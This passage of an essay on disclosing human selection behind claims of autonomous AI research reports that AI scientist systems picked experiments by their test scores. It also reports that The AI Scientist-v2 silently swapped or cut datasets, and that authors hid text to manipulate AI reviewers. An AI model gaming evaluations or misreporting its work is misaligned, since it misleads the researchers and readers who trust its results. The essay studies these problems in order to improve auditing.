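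The index counts direction and supervision as human involvement. A researcher who gives Claude the same high-level prompt five times and keeps the best result could fairly call this supervision, so the work could still be at AL4. The published percentage would not show that four results were discarded.

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, OpenAI is claiming less autonomy than the word "automated" suggests.

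OpenAI also reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure is valuable because most announcements don't mention steering at all, but it counts a one-word correction the same as a complete change of approach. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

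The intervention figure also doesn't measure selection. If a researcher gives four agents the same task and uses only one agent's work, the session that produced it may count as a success without intervention. OpenAI's researchers increasingly run four or more agents at once, though presumably often on different tasks. The company acknowledges that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue", but doesn't say how many they reject.

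| Scheme | What it counts as human involvement | Would it reveal many runs with one output kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, levels | Essential contributions to the core mathematics | No |
| Feng and colleagues, cards | The exchanges that led to the result | Only if the authors add the others |
| King | Setting goals and limits; at Level 2, also selection and approval | It may reveal selection, but not the number of runs |
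| *AutoResearch AI* | Controlling the work, verifying it and taking responsibility | It may reveal human judging, but not the number of runs |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Planning, steering and review | No |
| *ZGCM-1* | Direction and judgement in each kind of task | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Points where people enter the work | It reveals whether the team disclosed this, but not the numbers |
| Anthropic's index | Direction and supervision | No |
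| OpenAI's intervention rate | Stepping in during a task | No |

Most of these schemes don't capture selection because they describe either a system or a finished result, and selection is a choice among results. Suppose one team publishes the first proof its system writes, and another publishes the best of sixty. If nobody helped with either proof, both are at the same autonomy level and can have identical interaction cards. An autonomy level would have to describe the whole project to distinguish them, and even then it couldn't replace selection counts.

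### A fuller record

Several parts of these schemes are worth keeping. The interaction card includes the prompts, and Ding and colleagues' survey adds attempts and selection. King proposes attaching a machine-readable record to every scientific claim, listing the evidence for it, the experiments chosen and why, and what people and machines each contributed.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a good model for recording human steering. This case study of an agent that designed neural networks lists every human intervention in the project. At the start, people gave the agent a research question, design constraints and a computing budget. When progress stalled, they told it to focus on structural changes instead of adjusting settings. They also required it to read its full research log at the start of each session.

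The paper calls all these interventions strategic and credits the agent with every tactical decision, such as which hypothesis to test. Some readers will think that telling a stalled agent to stop adjusting settings was a large contribution. Those readers can disagree with the label and still use the log, because it describes what people did.

A disclosure record that combines these parts would have nine fields:

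- **Problem source.** Who proposed the problem, and why did they think the system could solve it? An earlier success on an easier version belongs here.
- **Prompts and changes.** The record should include the first prompt and every later version. A sentence added after a failure may contain the most important human idea in the project.
- **Attempt count.** This includes trial runs and other models given the same prompt, with attempts on other problems listed separately.
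- **Selection count.** Alongside the numbers and the picker, each stage needs its criterion and the date on which the team fixed it.
- **Steering.** A dated list of interventions is enough, provided that it describes what people said or changed.
- **Edits.** The easiest way to show these is to publish the raw output next to the final version.
- **Checks.** The team states who checked which parts, what they found, and what nobody checked.
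- **Prior-work search.** This field says who looked for earlier solutions, and where. It should include unpublished work that the team knew about.
- **Cost.** The total should include failed attempts and the hours that experts spent reading outputs.

The next table illustrates these fields with The AI Scientist-v2's workshop experiment and Aletheia's sweep of the Erdős problems. It is not an adopted standard. "Not located" marks details that may still exist in released logs or supplements.

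| Field | AI Scientist-v2, three workshop papers | Aletheia, Erdős sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Problem source | People supplied the workshop's theme, and the system proposed ideas. People chose the data for one paper. | The team used all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's site. |
| Prompts and changes | People changed the instructions after the first batch of ideas and adapted the writing instructions to the workshop. The team released prompts. | Aletheia received the problems without the site's definitions. The team released prompts and outputs. |
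| Attempt count | 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups. Earlier trial runs: not located. | One sweep of 700 problems, then more runs on problems with good answers. Number of later runs: not located. |
| Selection count: numbers and pickers | Team members chose three ideas, then one experiment and one write-up for each. | Aletheia's checker cut 700 to 212, mathematicians cut these to 27, specialists to 13, and literature searches to 4. |
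| Selection count: criteria | Published accounts differ: one stresses scientific quality, another working code and correct formatting. Reasons for rejecting each draft: not located. | Correctness, the intended meaning of the problem, and novelty. |
| Steering | People changed the instructions between batches. It is unclear whether they also asked for repeated experiments after seeing results. | None reported during the sweep. |
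| Edits | None to the submitted papers. | People corrected minor errors, rewrote the printed solutions and replaced one with a later run's answer. |
| Checks | Three team members read papers and checked code. Outside reviewers never saw the other 34 write-ups. | Experts graded the answers that the checker approved. Nobody measured how many good answers it had rejected. |
| Prior-work search | The system searched for similar papers when it generated ideas. Further searches by people: not located. | The team, outside experts and later readers searched. They found earlier solutions to four problems for which Aletheia had written its own proof. |
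| Cost | Several hours to somewhat more than 15 hours of running time per paper. Total cost and staff hours: not located. | The first human screening was essentially complete 12 days after the sweep ended. Total cost and staff hours: not located. |

This table shows that people made every cut between runs in the workshop experiment, while Aletheia's own checker made the first and largest cut in the Erdős sweep. The difference would matter to a laboratory that wanted to use either system without help from its developers.

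The missing staff hours matter for the same reason. The Aletheia team had few specialists, so it used non-specialists for the first screening to quickly reduce the number of outputs the specialists had to check. It accepted that some of the non-specialists' judgements might be less reliable. A university without such specialists could run the same software and still be unable to find the four new results.

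These two teams disclosed far more than most. If OpenAI filled in the same record for the ten mathematical results it announced in August 2026, it would have to leave the attempt count blank or release new information. A standard form would show readers that the number is missing, which they have to notice for themselves in an ordinary announcement.

### Is this too much to ask?

Keeping this record takes work, some of which can't be automated. Software can count runs and save prompts, but the researcher has to explain why they preferred the third draft to the fourth. Such choices are especially hard to reconstruct months later, so it is more practical to write a sentence about each one when it is made. For a long, informal conversation with a model, an estimate such as "about fifty prompts over two weeks" is imprecise but still lets readers see that the result didn't come from one question.

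Most uses of AI also don't need the full record. A biologist who asked a chatbot to tidy some code doesn't need to report a selection count. Feng and colleagues apply their minimum standard only to results where the AI's contribution was essential, and it would be sensible to require the full record only for claims of autonomy. A company that finds the record too burdensome could then announce its result without saying that the AI worked alone.

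Confidentiality is a better reason to leave some fields incomplete. Prompts may contain unpublished ideas or commercial secrets, but the number of attempts rarely reveals either. OpenAI, for example, said it had posed about 4,000 problems to its unreleased model but did not publish the prompts.

A second objection is that human researchers don't disclose their failed attempts either. Mathematicians don't list the approaches they abandoned, and earlier failures don't make a proof less correct. If a company claims only that a theorem is true, it should have to provide a proof and credit earlier work, like any other author.

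An autonomy claim needs more evidence because it is also about the system, and people will use it to predict what the system can do next. Scientists expect to see the failures when human research makes a claim about how often something works. For example, they would not accept a drug trial that reported only the patients who recovered.

Showing only the best work can hide more failures by an AI system than by a person, because a person can finish only a few papers a year and an AI system has no such limit. University hiring committees treat an applicant's list of published papers as evidence of ability even though it leaves out failed projects, but the applicant's limited output also limits how many failures the list can hide.

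## Requiring disclosure and checking it

A team can fill in a disclosure record and still leave out its discarded runs, and readers of the finished paper will seldom be able to tell. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, from a conference they organised for research done mainly by AI. A language model reviewing one submission called it "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer noticed that the experiments did not fully cover the paper's three datasets, but couldn't say whether the authors had left the work unfinished or shown only the positive results.

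### A test for hidden selection

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied this problem under controlled conditions in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task, so that the answers could not have been in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The system has to design and train a model that learns the rule from labelled examples, then write a paper about it.

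The researchers looked for four faults.

| Fault | How they tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offered 20 datasets of concealed difficulty and asked for four | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy ones if it could see earlier best scores. |
| Training on the test data | Flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an honest model could score only about 80% or 70% | No sign of this, but both systems sometimes used part of the data or made up their own |
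| Reporting only the flattering measure | Defined two equally valid measures and added noise that hurt one more than the other | No sign of this, but the choice often depended on which measure the prompt listed first |
| Choosing experiments by their test scores | Reversed the test scores of finished experiments | Both systems did this |

The made-up data probably explains the impossible accuracies that Undark reported. The AI Scientist-v2 claimed 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs on the noisy data, and in those runs it had replaced or cut down the dataset it was given. Its papers did not always mention the change.

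The last fault is the closest to human selection. Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of a model, and a test set that they use once, at the end. If they compare versions on the test set instead, they will tend to pick one that got lucky there, and the score they report will be too high. Luo and colleagues tested for this as follows:

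1. The system carries out a full project and logs every experiment, with its scores on all three sets.
2. The researchers take five experiments from the log that rank in the same order on every score.
3. They show these five to the part of the system that decides which experiment goes forward, and record its choice.
4. They reverse the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now has the worst test score, and so on down the list. Nothing else changes.
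5. They show the altered five to the system and record its choice again.

They did this ten times for each of twenty projects, which gave 200 choices before the reversal and 200 after it. A system that ignored test scores would choose in much the same way before and after.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
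|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the experiment with the worst validation score until the researchers gave that experiment the best test score, and then chose it about half the time. Part of the shift may be reasonable caution. A careful person might also avoid an experiment that did well in validation but badly on the test, because the mismatch suggests that something went wrong. That could explain why the systems stopped choosing the experiment they had previously favoured, but not why the AI Scientist-v2 so often chose the one with the worst validation score.

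Both systems could inflate their results without any intention to deceive, because their developers had given the selection step access to the test results. The selection is automatic, so it counts as part of the system, but it still inflates the result, and the paper shows only the winning experiment.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then checked whether an AI auditor could find the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and gave them to a Gemini model with instructions on what to look for. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for AI-generated research, and this result is a good argument for doing so.

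The improved auditor still makes many mistakes. When the fault was selection by test score, it caught 67% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions had this fault, the auditor would flag 67 of them along with 243 sound papers, so only about 22% of the flagged papers would have the fault. An editor could use it to decide which papers to examine, but not which to reject. The model dates from May 2025, and a newer one would probably do better.

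It can also be hard to tell whether an auditor is wrong. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), researchers read a sample of 20 warnings an AI auditor had raised about supposedly correct scientific code. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, and others came from contradictions in the instructions. The researchers did not establish which warnings identified real defects.

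The main problem is that the logs might be incomplete, which a better auditor would not solve. The auditor in the experiment received the records of every attempt, but in a real submission the team decides what to send. Sakana AI could have supplied a complete and honest log of its successful workshop paper without revealing the other 23 write-ups of the same experiment. A log also doesn't show whether a researcher read drafts over the weekend or asked a different chatbot for the idea that rescued the project. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in the logs. They also edited some logs by hand to match the faults they had planted, so a dishonest team could presumably edit its logs to hide a fault.

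Many projects release too little for even a basic audit. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 collections of code, results and reports that automated research agents produced. It classed 92 of them as unverifiable, 79 of those because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

When the files exist, an audit can show whether a paper matches them. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a check of one AI-written report against its source code, settings, citations and reported figures, which found no substantive mismatch. A check like this should catch invented results, but a paper reporting only the best of a hundred runs would also pass, because that run did produce the reported numbers.

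### What conferences and journals require

Agents4Science made the most detailed attempt to measure AI involvement. Authors chose one of four categories for each stage of their project: A if people did at least 95% of the work, B if people did most of it, C if AI did most of it, and D if AI did at least 95%. According to an expert comment in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, less than a third of submissions reported category D for developing the hypothesis, almost half for data analysis, and more than half for writing. People therefore stayed most involved in deciding what to study.

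Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3% reported category D at every stage, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. However, 14.9% is only about seven papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

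These percentages are hard to interpret when people selected the output. A researcher who reads fifty AI-written drafts and submits one unchanged could put the writing in category D, because the AI wrote every word. Another who did the same might count the days spent reading and choose C. The same problem affects the conference's public autonomy score out of 12, which combined the four answers, according to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*.

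In *AI Capabilities*, Agents4Science also allows human co-authors to offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, and tells them to document their contributions clearly. The *Call For Papers* for a 2026 successor, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), requires one checklist on the AI's role and autonomy and another on where and how people intervened. The second is the most direct question about human work in any of these rules. But some authors who ran a system fifty times and kept one paper would say they never intervened, so the checklist would have to mention selection explicitly.

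Conferences for ordinary research mainly ask authors what they used AI for. In 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, and required a human author even if a model had produced all of the research. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* adds a section to each paper where authors must report whether AI proposed hypotheses, implemented methods, interpreted results or supplied critical parts of a proof. It only recommends reporting whether AI found the research topic, although this matters a great deal for a claim of autonomy. The policy's sample text also explains how the authors checked the AI's work, for example by having two people test the code.

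NeurIPS (2026) requires authors in its main track to describe AI agents that are an important, original or non-standard part of the method. An AI scientist system would presumably qualify. In recent years, its general paper checklist has also asked whether a project used more computing than the reported experiments, including for failed experiments. This comes close to asking about discarded runs, but a "yes" doesn't show how many there were.

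NeurIPS required authors in its separate track for position papers to write their papers largely themselves, and it decided to ask for evidence of substantial human engagement in 123 submissions, or 12.7% of the total. These authors have a reason to exaggerate how much people did, while a company claiming autonomy has a reason to play it down. Dated prompts and drafts would help check either claim.

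The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a detailed 2026 policy on language models, but the policy applies to reviewing, not to authors' research. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that a paper's authors should be exactly the people who made a significant contribution.

Journals have concentrated on authorship too. Nature's journals and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, do not accept AI systems as authors, because software cannot take responsibility for a paper. They expect authors to disclose how they used AI. The organisers of the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025 (Agents4Science) object that such bans encourage researchers to hide the AI's contribution. They may be right, but allowing AI authors would not reveal human selection either.

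| Venue's rules on AI use | What authors report about the AI | What they report about people | Do the rules mention discarded runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science, 2025 | Its share of the work at four stages | Their contributions | No |
| CAISc, 2026 | Models, roles and autonomy | Where and how they intervened | No |
| ICLR | The tasks it did | How they checked its work | No |
| NeurIPS, 2026 main track | Its role in the method, if important or unusual | Nothing specific | No |
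| ICML, 2026 | Nothing; the policy covers reviewing | Nothing | No |

### Two models from medicine

Medical researchers faced a similar problem, because a company could run several trials of a drug and publish only those that went well. Since 2005, ICMJE member journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before the first patient enrols, as a condition of publication. The entry states the treatment, the planned number of participants and the main outcome. Because the entry remains public, other researchers can see if the results never appear or if the published paper reports a different main outcome.

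An AI research team would register its problems, the version of its system, the maximum number of runs, the budget, the criterion for success and the person or program that would apply it. The team could change the plan later but would have to date each change. It could still do exploratory work without registering it, as long as it described the work as exploratory. In the invented project on arithmetic word problems, the two researchers might have registered ten ideas with two runs each. After all twenty runs failed, they would have had to register the extra instruction and the fifty additional runs as a change, so readers would know that the original plan had produced nothing.

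The other model is the participant flow diagram, part of the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials. It shows how many people the researchers assessed, how many they excluded and why, how many received each treatment, how many dropped out, and how many the final analysis includes. Anyone who leaves the trial has to appear in one of the boxes. The same accounting for the invented project would look like this:

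| Stage | Started with | Removed, and why | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 190 that the researchers did not choose | 10 |
| First runs, two per idea | 20 | 20 that tested the model on its own training data | 0 |
| Second runs, five per idea | 50 | None | 50 |
| Check of the code | 50 | 44 with programming errors | 6 |
| Final choice | 6 | 5 that the researchers found less interesting | 1 |

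This is a stricter selection count, because the numbers have to add up. If a team leaves out an embarrassing run, readers can spot the gap as long as they know how many runs there were originally. Registration gives them that number, so the two methods work much better together than separately.

Some researchers already use parts of this approach with AI agents. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), Claude and GPT models helped design experiments, write code and draft analyses. The researchers froze the plan for each experiment before they opened its random seeds. They computed a hash of each plan, a short code that changes if the file changes. They also tested each analysis program on cases with known answers before running it on the real results.

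A hash is convincing only if someone outside the team holds a dated copy. Even then, a team could hash ten plans and reveal the one that worked. A public registry would prevent this by showing all ten.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform whose records come closer to a flow diagram. On this platform, Brain Researcher, AI agents analyse brain-imaging data. The platform lists the candidate datasets, tools and settings in a ledger before anyone commits to a plan. A human researcher, a critic or an evaluation program then approves, revises or blocks the plan. After the analysis, claims that fail the final check stay in the files for that run. Software could turn these records into most of a flow diagram, but a complete diagram would also have to count the runs that people started and abandoned, which are the easiest to leave out.

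### Getting truthful answers from companies

The venues' rules do not apply to blog posts or messages on X, where companies usually make autonomy claims. Journals still have some influence because companies also want peer-reviewed publications. Sakana AI's table of ideas, experiments and write-ups appeared in the supplement to its *Nature* article, a year after the original announcement, although it is unclear whether the journal asked for it.

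In the meantime, if a company doesn't give the number of attempts, readers and journalists can treat its announcement as evidence only that the system succeeded at least once. A company with a good success rate would then have a reason to publish it.

Companies may reasonably want to keep their prompts secret. They could show the prompts to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or publish a hash of the prompts immediately and the prompts themselves later. NeurIPS reviewers already have to keep submitted code confidential, and the same duty could cover logs. But reviewers often work for competing companies, so an auditor under contract would be safer for valuable prompts.

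The length of the logs is a more serious difficulty, because no volunteer reviewer will read the records of ten thousand agents. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes one conference's attempt to divide the work. Authors fill in a table with a row for each experimental figure or table in the main text, stating which code should reproduce it and how closely the results should agree. An AI agent checks the code, runs it where it can, and lists the results it could not verify. Authors have to respond only if the audit leads to an approved issue. The conference could also ask for the number of runs behind each result by adding a column to the table.

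Using an AI auditor creates a new weakness, because authors can write text meant to manipulate it. Agents4Science detected attempts to manipulate its AI reviewers in two submissions, and such text would be easy to hide in a log of several million words, so people would still need to read a random sample of the logs.

Authors can also lie on a form. ICLR may reject a paper without review if its authors break the disclosure rules, but somebody has to discover the violation first. After complaints about papers and reviews apparently written by language models, the conference's 2026 chairs announced further steps based on the same two principles, disclosure and responsibility for the content. Not every unsupported claim is a lie. Ding and colleagues list a system called Claw AI Lab, whose developers say its results feed back into its next experiments, but the released material contains no evidence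 of this feedback.

Bills are harder to falsify than a disclosure form. If a run costs $20 and a team reports three runs, an invoice for $1,400 calls for an explanation. The extra money may have paid for unrelated work, so the invoice gives only an upper limit on the number of runs. A company running its own model receives no invoice, so an auditor would need access to its internal usage records.

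### Running the system again

Outsiders can avoid relying on the company's account by running the system themselves. They would choose new problems of the same kind, so that the system could not already know the answers, and then fix the budget, give no help and grade every output, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath Erdős.

A few failed reruns would cast doubt on a claim that the system usually succeeds, but they would not prove the original announcement false. Similarly, the repeats Claude had found were real even though ten of its searches were unsuccessful.

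Repeating old work exactly is often impossible. When Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2, they had to replace its usual coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had retired it. They therefore tested a slightly different system from the one Sakana AI used. Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model without the company's cooperation, and few could afford to repeat a search like OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which cost several million dollars. For projects of that size, registering the work beforehand and giving an auditor access to the records are more realistic.

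A company can also publish everything its system produces. Analemma's Fully Automated Research System (FARS) began working in public on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in over 417 hours. The company released the papers with their code, intermediate files and automated reviews. If it published every paper the system finished, readers can calculate an average that human selection has not raised.

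In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present a tool to help readers cope with the large number of AI-written papers. It maps a collection by topic, groups the weaknesses that reviewers mention, and highlights papers that combine novelty with high scores. They tried it on the first 103 FARS papers. About three-quarters scored between 5 and 6, which the tool labels acceptable, and very few scored higher. Weak comparisons with existing methods and missing statistical tests were especially common among the low-scoring papers.

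The tool can help a small group of experts decide what to read, but it doesn't check whether a paper's claims are true. It uses the papers and their automated reviews, not the logs, so it would probably miss the faults that Luo and colleagues' auditor could find only with the logs and code. It also makes selection easier. If someone used the map to find the three best FARS papers and announced only those, the announcement would need to mention the other 163.
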